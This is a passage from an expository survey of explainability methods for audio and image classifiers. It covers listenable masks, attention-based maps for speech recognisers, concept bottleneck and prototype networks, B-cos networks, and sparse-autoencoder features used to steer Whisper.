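Here f is the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and y is the class it predicted for the full recording, correct or not. L is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to y. The λs weight the terms, and R penalises masks that keep too much.

Suppose the classifier assigns the kept part a siren probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1, and the removed part a probability of 0.05, for a loss of about 3.0. With both λs equal to 1, the total before the penalty is 0.1 − 3.0 = −2.9. A mask that left half the siren behind might give 0.7 for both parts, for a total of 0. The decoder therefore learns to keep the sounds that preserve the classifier's answer and remove none of them.

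Playing the result takes some care. Many classifiers use a mel spectrogram, which compresses the frequency axis and so cannot be converted exactly back into sound. L-MAC applies its mask to the uncompressed spectrogram instead. Even that records only the strength of each frequency, and rebuilding a waveform also requires the phase, which is the point each wave has reached in its cycle. L-MAC copies the phase φ from the original recording:

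explanation = ISTFT((M ⊙ X) e^(jφ))

The inverse short-time Fourier transform (ISTFT) adds the waves back together. *AGRI-Fidelity* (Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, LMAC-TD, whose decoder produces the explanation directly as a waveform.

Paissan and colleagues tested L-MAC on environmental sounds with speech mixed in. The mask kept about 5% of the spectrogram on average, and the classifier chose the same class from that part alone for 83% of the clips. Grad-CAM kept 22% and preserved the class for 73%. The comparison is tilted toward L-MAC because its decoder is trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. *Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) reports that its method mostly scored better than gradient methods on similar tests, for classifiers that match a recording to any text label a user supplies.

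Two further checks do not depend on those scores. When Paissan and colleagues deleted the cells L-MAC ranked highest and retrained the classifier on what remained, accuracy fell faster than after random deletions. They also replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one block of layers at a time. L-MAC's masks soon lost their focus, while Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed, which counts against Grad-CAM. The test is weaker evidence for L-MAC, since its decoder was trained on the original activations and would probably produce nonsense from scrambled ones anyway.

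### What listeners preferred

Paissan and colleagues also asked 15 people to rate explanations of nine recordings from 0 to 100. Four recordings came from L2I's demonstration page and five were new mixtures of two sounds. The listeners knew which class the model had predicted, and rated how well the explanation matched the part of the recording associated with that class. They were also told to consider sound quality.

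One version of L-MAC had extra training to bring the kept part closer to the original recording. The last column of the table comes from a separate test on mixtures of two sounds. It gives the share of clips for which the classifier chose the same class from the kept part alone as from the whole clip.

| Method | Rating, L2I's recordings | Rating, new mixtures | Same class from kept part |
|---|---|---|---|
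| L2I | 55.1 | 50.8 | 35% |
| L-MAC | 59.1 | 64.0 | 81% |
| L-MAC with extra training | 63.7 | 67.2 | 74% |

The listeners' favourite was less faithful than plain L-MAC. This is not surprising, since they were judging plausibility.

### A time span for every word

A speech recogniser makes many predictions in a row, so one map for the whole recording has little use. Someone checking a dictated prescription needs to know which moment of the recording produced the drug's name.

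Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, developed a method called LEAF-X for this purpose. As a transformer writes each token (a word or part of a word), its attention heads spread their weights over short slices of the audio, called frames. Some heads concentrate on a few frames and others spread their attention widely. LEAF-X measures the spread with entropy, H = −Σ a_t ln a_t, where a_t is the attention on frame t. In its simplest setting, it then weights each head by

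w = 1 − H / ln T

where T is the number of frames. With four frames, a head that attends only to frame 2 has an entropy of 0 and a weight of 1. A head that divides its attention equally between frames 1 and 2 has a weight of 0.5, and one that attends equally to all four has a weight of 0. Combining the three gives frame 2 a score of 0.83 and frame 1 a score of 0.17.

LEAF-X next combines the layers, as attention rollout does for images. It also multiplies the attention by the gradient of the token's log-probability, which reduces the score of frames that receive attention but have little effect on the output. An optional step disconnects each layer from the audio in turn and gives more influence to the layers whose disconnection makes the token less likely.

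Ranjan and colleagues used two opposite tests of faithfulness. The insertion test starts from masked audio, restores the highest-scoring frames first, and measures how quickly the correct words return. The deletion test removes the same frames from the full recording and measures how quickly errors appear. They show the insertion results as a curve, which they treat as supporting evidence, not proof. They also summarise the deletion results as a number, where lower is better. On Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, LEAF-X scored 0.45, compared with 0.51 for its best rival, an attention method called SaCo, and 0.72 for LIME. On a second model, LEAF-X scored 0.48 and SaCo 0.52. The researchers estimate that such scores vary by 0.03 to 0.08 between runs, so noise could explain LEAF-X's advantage over SaCo but not its advantage over LIME.

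The entropy weighting does seem to matter. Without it, LEAF-X's deletion score on Whisper rose to 0.57, almost the same as for raw attention.

Another of their tests checks whether the top-scoring frames overlap with when the speaker said the word. LEAF-X and SaCo scored almost the same, 0.72 and 0.73. This test is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness, because a recogniser can guess a short word such as "of" from the words around it, and a faithful map would then highlight very little of the word's own sound. Ranjan and colleagues list this as a case where their maps become less localised. They also found that maps tend to be diffuse for words the recogniser has invented, which could help a reviewer decide which parts of a transcript to replay.

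### Removing frequency bands from machine sounds

Factories use audio models to detect faults in equipment such as fans, gearboxes and valves. In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps for one of these models on 14 types of machine, with 200 test recordings for each type. They divided the spectrogram into five 1,600-hertz bands, blanked one band at a time, and recorded how much the model's fault score changed. A faithful attribution method should give the most relevance to the bands whose removal changes the score most. The table gives the rank correlation between relevance and score change, which is 1 when the orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

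| Method | Overall | Range across machines |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

Occlusion blanks small patches of the spectrogram and records how the score changes, so it is almost a small version of the test. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives it an advantage. The other methods' low scores are more informative, and Grad-CAM's negative correlations on three machines are a reason not to trust it on a new machine without checking.

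The test has some weaknesses. Five bands are a coarse division, and because the test averages over time, a map could highlight the right frequencies at the wrong moment and still do well. As outlined, the procedure also requires the researchers to retrain the model after removing each band. A retrained model may learn to use other bands, in which case the change in its score does not cleanly measure what the original model relied on.

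A band can also be relevant to a model's output without improving its performance. On one group of machines, removing the lowest band cut the model's AUC from 0.735 to 0.630, but removing the highest band raised it to 0.768. A faithful map should highlight any band the model uses, even if the model would do better without it.

### Planted noise in poultry recordings

Audible explanations suit chicken farms. If a model classifies birds as ill and the explanation plays the sound of a ventilation fan, the farmer knows immediately that the model is using the wrong sound, whereas on a spectrogram the fan may be just a faint horizontal band.

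Madabushi and colleagues created this kind of shortcut deliberately by adding high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy birds. They trained four different networks on the result, all of which classified at least 93% of recordings correctly, and used Integrated Gradients to find the cells each network relied on most. Their check, AGRI-Fidelity, shifts the four maps by random amounts in time and compares how much they agree before and after:

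false discovery rate ≈ agreeing cells after shifting / agreeing cells before shifting

Shifting changes nothing for a constant noise, so the rate is close to 1. When a sneeze fills a tenth of the recording, all four maps overlap on it before shifting, but afterwards the probability that they overlap at any given moment is only 0.1⁴, so the rate is about 0.1⁴ / 0.1, or 0.001. The reliability score is 1 minus the rate.

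The rate stayed near 1 for 81 of the 121 recordings with planted noise, and for 19 of the 139 without it. The check therefore caught about two-thirds of the affected recordings and wrongly flagged about one in seven of the others.

The researchers also scored four listenable methods on the same data. One measure was fidelity, or how much the networks' confidence dropped when the highlighted sounds were removed. LMAC-TD and audioLIME scored 0.91 and 0.92, L2I scored 0.56, and CoughLIME, a version of LIME for coughs, scored 0.15. Yet CoughLIME had the highest average reliability, 0.67, against 0.35 to 0.43 for the others, although reliability varied widely between recordings. Madabushi and colleagues explain that CoughLIME examines short stretches of sound, so it often highlighted brief events instead of the constant noise. If the networks were relying on the noise, those explanations were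 unfaithful, but they scored higher on reliability because they left the noise out.

The score is most useful for detecting one kind of shortcut, a sound that lasts throughout the recording. It would still rate a click at the start of every sick bird's recording as reliable, because the click is brief and all four networks would locate it at the same point. It would also reject a genuine symptom that was continuous, such as a constant wheeze.

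## The case for models built to be interpretable

All the methods so far are post-hoc, so someone has to check each explanation against the network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions with serious consequences should not depend on models explained this way. An explanation that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it, she points out, and could replace it. Any other explanation is sometimes wrong. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users who cannot tell which cases those are have little reason to trust it.

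An explanation could match all of a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though the first model never uses it. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it inferred that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, depends on race.

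This argument applies best to explanations that imitate a model, such as LIME's linear formula. An attribution map does not try to replace the network, so it can be correct without being complete. Rudin objects that maps leave out too much. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially the same. They show where the network found its evidence but not how it used it. Despite both objections, researchers can learn something true about a model by editing its input, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers on X-rays. But an edit tests only what someone thought to test, and Rudin wants a model whose steps anyone can read.

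For data in tables, an interpretable model can be very short. One of Rudin's examples predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On records from one Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests that governments could ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require sellers of opaque models to report how well interpretable ones perform.

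She also gives a reason to expect such models often exist. Many different models can usually fit a limited dataset with nearly equal accuracy, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand, although finding it may take a lot of computation and expert time.

However, no one could follow a list of rules about 50,000 pixels. Rudin accepts that each field needs its own definition of interpretability. For images, she starts from how experts point to parts of a picture and say why those parts matter when they explain a classification to one another.

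### Concept bottleneck models

A birdwatcher might identify a sparrow by its striped chest and brown wings. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to work through named properties like these. One part of the model, g, turns the image x into a list of concept scores, and a second part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

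Their bird model had 112 concepts and 200 species, and f was a single linear layer, so each species had one weight per concept. Another model graded arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Its f was a small neural network, which is harder to read than a list of weights, but a user can still change a concept and see how that affects the grade.

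Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it:

- Independent training fits g to predict the concepts from images, and separately fits f to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the concept scores that g produces, including its mistakes.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λ Σ_j L_j, where L_Y is the error in the answer, L_j is the error in concept j, and λ sets how much the concepts count.

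The choice affects what a concept score means. As λ approaches 0, joint training ignores the concept labels and produces an ordinary network. In a knee model trained with a very small λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate, so the scores evidently no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

A user can correct a concept that the model gets wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a song sparrow, which has a striped chest, but the model misses the stripes.

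| Concept | Score | Weight for song sparrow | Weight for chipping sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.1 | 3 | −2 |
| Reddish cap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Brown wings | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives song sparrow a logit of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5. Chipping sparrow gets −0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the model predicts the wrong species. A user who recognizes the striped chest can change the first score to 1, even without knowing the species. Song sparrow's logit then rises to 4.2 and chipping sparrow's falls to 0.1, so the model predicts song sparrow.

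In the sequential and joint bird models, f takes concept logits, which have no natural maximum, so Koh and colleagues set a corrected logit to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related concepts together, since a person who identifies the wing colour determines every wing-colour concept. On the knee X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The corrections came from labels in the dataset, so the result does not show how well a radiologist working with the model would do. Independent training gave the best results once all the concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true concepts.

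Correcting a concept shows how the model responds to it, which may differ from what would happen if the concept changed in a patient. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might help a model predict arthritis without causing the disease.

Concepts can also make a model rely less on some shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, and the concept models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share concepts such as black wings, so these concepts appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was less useful for predicting them than for predicting the species.

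All of this depends on the image affecting the answer only through the explanation. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) notes that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the answer still depends on the input as well as the written steps, so the steps may not be the real reasons for it.

However, the first half of a concept bottleneck model is still an ordinary network, so a score labelled "striped chest" might come from the grass behind the bird. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found that models with accurate concept scores can still use the wrong part of the image.

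### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling 112 properties of thousands of birds is expensive, and many newer models avoid it by using a vision-language model such as CLIP. A vision-language model turns images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when the phrase fits the image. A developer asks a language model for properties that distinguish the classes, such as "striped chest", then uses the similarity between the embeddings of each image and each phrase as the concept score.

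Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a serious flaw in several of these designs. The concept scores are a linear function of the image embedding e, and the answer is a linear function of the scores, so the two steps collapse into one:

W_f (W_c e) = (W_f W_c) e = W e

With enough concepts, a classifier that relies on concept scores can do as well as one that has no concepts, whatever the concepts are named. Suppose an embedding contains only two numbers, a and b, and the best evidence for "sparrow" is 2a. A developer names two concepts after terms from Roman law, and their scores are a + b and a − b. The classifier adds the scores and gets 2a. Tapli and colleagues used Roman law terms, and also random strings of letters, and their linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly among 100 everyday categories.

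To fix this, they put a ReLU inside the step that produces the concept scores, so that the two steps no longer reduce to a single matrix. The choice of concepts then affects accuracy. Checking for this effect is a useful test of whether a model depends on its concepts, but it does not show that the "striped chest" score responds to stripes.

Another approach finds the concepts first and names them afterwards. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and each feature is a candidate concept. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with thousands of such features and an opaque classifier as the teacher. It finds the images on which the concept model differs most from the teacher, searches for features in the regions that only the teacher relied on, and adds the one that best accounts for the difference to the concept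 model. It repeats this until the concept model is nearly as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

The result is often only a few dozen concepts. An automated system proposes names by editing images and checking which changes affect a feature. Stammer and colleagues say a person should still check the names, which is feasible for a few dozen features but not for thousands. The check matters because if the teacher relies on a hospital tag, the software could select a feature for the tag. A reader of the finished list would at least have a chance to notice that feature.

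### Prototype networks

Rudin's own example for images is ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a picture with parts of pictures from its training data. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) trained it on 200 species of birds. It learned ten examples, called prototypes, for each species. The model classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a 7 × 7 grid of patches, each described by a few hundred numbers.
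2. The network measures the squared distance d² between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity: s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. It keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, which comes from the patch that matches best.
4. It multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to get a logit for each species.

If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a prototype head of that species, and the wing scored 4.392 against a prototype wing. With weights of 1, these two matches would add about 10.9 to the logit. The explanation shows the matching pairs and the scores the network used.

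Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes so that patches lie close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same species, so that a user can see the prototype as part of a real photograph. The third adjusts the final weights and pushes those that connect a prototype to other species towards 0. This discourages the network from identifying a bird mainly by what it does not resemble.

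*AudioProtoPNet* (2024) applies the same design to birdsong. Its prototypes come from spectrograms of training recordings, so one might be a short trill typical of a species. The network compares the prototypes with patches of a new spectrogram and adds up the similarities. Because several birds may sing at once, the network gives each species a separate score.

### When similar patches look different

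*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these models, explains that researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable because its last layer is simple, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) accept the arithmetic but question what the similarities mean, because the network measures distance between lists of numbers, and two patches with similar numbers may look nothing alike to a person.

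They first showed this with noise too faint for people to see. In one photograph, ProtoPNet had correctly matched a bird's head with a prototype head. After the researchers added the noise, the prototype head matched the bird's stomach with an even higher score. The network still identified the species correctly, so users could not tell from its answer that the explanation was now wrong.

Such noise has to be designed deliberately, and ordinary networks are vulnerable to it too. A second experiment revealed a more worrying problem, because it could arise by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which shrinks image files and leaves faint blocky marks, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. They tested the network on compressed and uncompressed copies of the same photographs. The copies looked almost identical, but similarity to the prototypes dropped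 sharply without the compression. The network had learned to use the compression marks as a shortcut, while its explanations still showed heads and wings.

ProtoPNet's explanation in this case describes the calculation correctly but is still misleading, because a person who sees two matching heads assumes the match is based on the heads. The box around each match adds to the problem because it shows only approximately which pixels produced the match. The software draws it by stretching a 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph, much as Grad-CAM does.

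Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the similarities more stable but somewhat reduced accuracy. A later prototype network, PIP-Net, includes training on altered images in its design. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) explains that PIP-Net learns to give the same prototype scores to two altered versions of one image, which indirectly teaches it what people regard as the same. It can learn this only for the kinds of alteration its developers included.

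*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines prototypes with named concepts. The model cuts an image into parts, matches each part with a prototype, and looks up the prototype's concepts in a table that lists them next to its picture. If only two prototypes in the table have the concept "red", then "red" means resembling one of those two pictures. A user can check the table for mistakes before the model classifies anything.

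The design addresses the gap between a prototype's numbers and its picture in two ways. The model converts each prototype into its picture and back into numbers, then uses only the result, so the prototype cannot contain information that is missing from the picture. It also blanks out the rest of the image before matching a part, so the match cannot depend on the background.

Users can also repair the table. Colamonaco and colleagues trained models on simple images, deliberately giving some of them wrong concept labels. The models learned some wrong prototypes as a result, such as a picture of one digit listed as another. In one test, deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy from 93% to 97%, and relabelling them raised it to 98%.

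This partly answers Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. The table shows which pictures define a concept, but a neural network still determines which picture a new part resembles. Compression artifacts or faint noise within the part could change the match, and the main experiments did not test for this.

### B-cos networks

Another design keeps a network's usual layers but changes the calculation inside each unit so that any output can be explained exactly. *B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced this design, and *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) extended it to many standard image models.

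An ordinary unit computes wᵀx, the sum of its inputs x weighted by w. A B-cos unit first scales its weights to length 1, written ŵ, and then computes

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The cosine is 1 when the weights and the inputs point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. B is a fixed number, often 2. For inputs (3, 4) and weights (1, 0), the ordinary sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so with B = 2 the output is 1.8. Weights of (0.6, 0.8) point in the same direction as the inputs and give 5, the largest output possible for these inputs.

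Since the cosine is just a number once the input is known, it can be absorbed into the weights. The first unit then has effective weights of (0.6, 0), and 0.6 × 3 is again 1.8. The same applies to every unit in a layer, so for a given input the layer amounts to multiplication by a matrix W̃. A whole network is a series of such multiplications, which combine into one:

f(x) = W̃_L … W̃_2 W̃_1 x = W(x) x

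W(x) differs for each image, but multiplying it by the image gives the model's output exactly. Input i contributes W(x)_ci × x_i to the logit of class c, and these contributions add up to the logit.

Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary ReLU network can be rewritten in nearly the same way. The resulting matrix usually looks like noise to a person, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) explains that the network's weights need not align with the input. In a B-cos network, a unit produces a large output only if its weights resemble its input. Training rewards a large logit for the correct class, so the weights come to resemble patterns typical of that class and often look like the object when displayed as an image.

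To keep the account complete, Böhle and colleagues remove the bias, a constant that ordinary units add and that does not belong to any pixel. They also store each colour value v together with 1 − v, because a black pixel, normally stored as 0, could otherwise never contribute anything. Integrated Gradients has this problem with a black baseline. In vision transformers a small gap remains, because part of the logit comes from learned numbers that mark each patch's position.

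To test the maps, Böhle and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the positive contribution to each class fell on the correct image. The built-in explanations did better than post-hoc methods on every type of network tested.

Contributions that sum exactly to the output still do not let a user predict what would happen if part of the image were missing. For example, a tiny network with inputs (3, 4) and B = 2 has two units in its first layer, with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one unit in its second layer, with weights (0.8, 0.6). The output is 3.07, to which the first input contributes 1.32 and the second 1.76. Setting the first input to 0 lowers the output by 1.63, but setting the second to 0 lowers it by only 1.15. The input with the smaller contribution has the larger effect when removed because removing an input also changes W(x).

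Like other attribution maps, a B-cos map shows which pixels contributed but not what they depict. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by inserting a sparse autoencoder between the layers of a B-cos network. The later layers receive only the autoencoder's features, so each logit is an exact sum of feature contributions, and each feature's activation is an exact sum of pixel contributions. In one example, a feature for the colour yellow supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

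Parchami-Araghi and colleagues criticise concept bottleneck and prototype models because the network that detects the concepts remains opaque. Their own model avoids this, but someone still has to decide that a feature means "yellow". To check that a feature responds to the same thing in different images, the researchers use DINOv2, itself an opaque vision network, to compare the regions the feature highlights.

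## The case for reading a model's internal features

FaCT builds its features into the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability instead look for features in networks that are already trained, and leave those networks unchanged. They want an explanation to name what the network detected, which an attribution map does not do, and to trace how each detection affected the output.

### What single units respond to

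One way to find out what a unit detects is to look through the images that activate it most. Feature visualization creates an image for the purpose instead. Software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels x to raise the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where η sets the size of each step. Attribution methods use the same kind of gradient to score pixels, but here it changes them. Without restrictions, the result is usually a meaningless fine-grained pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, produced recognisable eyes, fur and buildings by requiring, for example, that the image still activate the unit after a slight shift or rotation.

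Someone still has to decide what such a picture shows. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, relied instead on photographs in which people had outlined and named objects, parts and textures. Their software marked the areas where a unit was most active and measured the overlap with each concept:

overlap = area in both / area in either

If a unit's marked areas cover 600 pixels, the outlined lamps cover 800, and 400 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 400 / 1,000, or 0.4. The method needs no guesswork, but it can find only concepts on the list.

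Other researchers traced the connections between units, which they called circuits. Most of this work used InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google developed in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described a car unit that takes its input from units for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights show that windows raise the car unit's activation near the top of its field of view and lower it near the bottom, while wheels do the reverse.

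The most thorough example concerned units that respond to curves at particular angles. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues described how the network builds these units from simpler line and curve units. Few explanations of a neural network have passed a test as demanding as the one they gave theirs. They wrote a program that set all the weights according to their description, and the resulting artificial units responded to curves much as the originals did.

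Feature visualization is easier to manipulate when used on its own. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks that behaved normally on photographs but produced arbitrary pictures of the researchers' choosing when someone visualized their units. Extra units detected synthetic images and switched the network to a different calculation. That takes deliberate tampering, but the researchers also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images differently from photographs through most of their layers. The curve findings are less vulnerable to this objection because they also rest on photographs and the network's weights.

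### Units with several meanings

Many units in InceptionV1 were harder to describe than the curve units. The best-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such units, which researchers call polysemantic, are hard to interpret because a high activation does not show which meaning applies. Tracing a circuit through them is even harder. After assembling its car unit, InceptionV1 spread the car signal over several units in the next layer that mainly responded to dogs.

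The leading explanation was superposition. A network may need to represent more features than it has units, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many units. The patterns overlap, but the interference is tolerable if only a few features are present at once. As Cammarata explains in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), this would make the mix of meanings in a unit almost arbitrary, and researchers would have to untangle the network before they could study it.

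### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

A sparse autoencoder tries to do the untangling. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths f, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the activations:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU, and each column of W_dec is the pattern that one feature adds to the activations. Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained theirs to minimise

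‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_k |f_k|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to 0.

A network with two units and three features shows how this works. Let all the biases be 0 and σ be ReLU.

| Feature | Pattern across the two units | Encoder weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cat face | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Car front | (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
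| Grass | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

A cat face of strength 4 gives activations of (4, 4), and a car front of strength 4 gives (4, −4). The first unit is 4 in both cases, so the two can't be told apart from that unit alone. For (4, 4), the encoder computes 4 for cat face, 0 for car front and −4 for grass, and ReLU changes the −4 to 0. The decoder then rebuilds (4, 4) exactly from the cat face value.

Strengths of 5 for cat face, 1 for car front and 2 for grass would also rebuild (4, 4). With λ = 0.1, however, the penalty for that answer is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for the cat face alone, so it favours the simpler description.

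The method can fail when features occur together. For example, a cat face of strength 4 on grass of strength 2 gives (2, 4). The encoder returns 3 for cat face and nothing for grass, so the decoder rebuilds (3, 3) instead of (2, 4). An explanation based on these features would leave out the grass.

Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the strongest features. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) used this design to study every encoder layer of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. In the versions they analysed most closely, each autoencoder turned 768 activations into 6,144 features and kept about 50 of them for each short slice of sound.

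### Naming the features

The autoencoder's features come without labels. A researcher can try to label a feature by looking at the images or playing the sounds that activate it most, but this is slow with thousands of features. Aparin and colleagues automated part of this work. Their software joined the moments when a feature was active into two-second clips, a captioning model described each clip, and a language model combined the descriptions into one label.

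This produced labels such as "ringing alarms" and "birds chirping", which were missing from the datasets' own annotations. It worked less well on speech. A feature that responded to the syllable "ba" was labeled "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had learned mostly from music and other sounds. That label is true of the clips but leaves out the syllable that the feature responds to.

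Labels for image features can mislead in a similar way. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a feature labelled "dog" may respond to a whole dog or only to the texture of fur. To tell these cases apart in CLIP, they cropped each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch, and compared where the feature was active in the area both crops shared. A feature that depends on local detail should stay active on the same patches, while one that depends on the whole scene may move. They then removed the stable and unstable features separately from CLIP's activations and found that the stable ones mainly carried fine spatial detail and the unstable ones carried information about the whole scene.

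The features may also reflect the particular autoencoder rather than the network. Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same activations from different random starting points, and counted a feature as recurring if the other autoencoder had a feature that was active on mostly the same audio. They report that more than half recurred, but their figures for HuBERT show this only in the later layers.

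| HuBERT layer | Features that recurred, of 6,144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

Two researchers who studied layer 1 with different random starts would therefore get largely different lists of features. Even in layer 12, only 180 of HuBERT's features matched one of Whisper's. This mismatch is less of a problem, because the two models had different training and may well process speech differently.

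### Changing a feature to test its role

A label shows only that a feature tends to be active when something is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the feature and run the rest of the network on the result:

x_steered = W_dec (f + α s) + b_dec

The list s specifies which features to raise or lower, and α sets by how much. In the two-unit example, lowering the cat face from 4 to 0 changes the activations from (4, 4) to (0, 0). If the logit for "cat" stays the same, the network did not depend on that feature for its answer. Changing features this way is called steering when the purpose is to control the output.

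Paek and colleagues steered autoencoders trained on the internal codes of audio generators. They fitted a linear classifier to predict pitch, loudness and brightness of tone from the features, then added the classifier's weights for a chosen value to the features. In their example, this moved a piece of choral music towards the chosen pitch and left its other properties largely the same. The classifier predicted pitch from the features with 75% to 87% accuracy, compared with 17% to 46% for brightness.

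Completely removing a concept from a model can require deleting many features. Aparin and colleagues deleted the features that best distinguished the spoken letter "A" from other vowels, starting with the most useful. They had to delete 1,152 features, or about 19% of the total, to make the letter almost disappear. Recognition of the other vowels stayed fairly stable until they had deleted more than 27%. The features partly separate "A" from other sounds, but no single feature represents it.

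The researchers also used steering to correct a known fault in Whisper, which sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings of pure noise. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and they counted a false detection when this estimate fell below 0.5 for a noise recording. They trained a simple classifier to predict false detections from the features, then shifted the 100 most informative features away from the values that predicted them. False detections fell from 37% to 11% of noise recordings, while the share of wrong words in real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Tripling the shift nearly eliminated false detections but made 98.4% of the words in real speech wrong.

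In a follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested smaller sets of features on about 27,000 recordings without speech. They shifted 25 features in the small version of Whisper and 10 in each of two layers of the large one.

| Measure | Small, before and after | Large, before and after |
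|---|---|---|
| Non-speech recordings accepted as speech | 72.6%, 14.1% | 86.9%, 27.3% |
| Word errors in clear English speech | 3.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 3.7% |
| Character errors in Chinese speech | 22.0%, 79.0% | 9.3%, 59.9% |

The autoencoders' training data included no Chinese speech. Passing Chinese speech through them without steering already increased the errors, so some of the damage came from poor reconstruction. Anyone who steers a feature should therefore compare the result with the unsteered reconstruction as well as with the original network.

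Steering with the features worked much better than the usual alternative, which adds the average difference between the activations of good and bad cases. In the large model, that alternative reduced the rate only from 86.9% to 82.4%. An earlier method, which retrains a few of Whisper's attention heads, worked better than feature steering. On one set of city sounds, Whisper accepted 15.5% of recordings as speech with this method, compared with 19.9% with feature steering, and the retraining caused fewer word errors.

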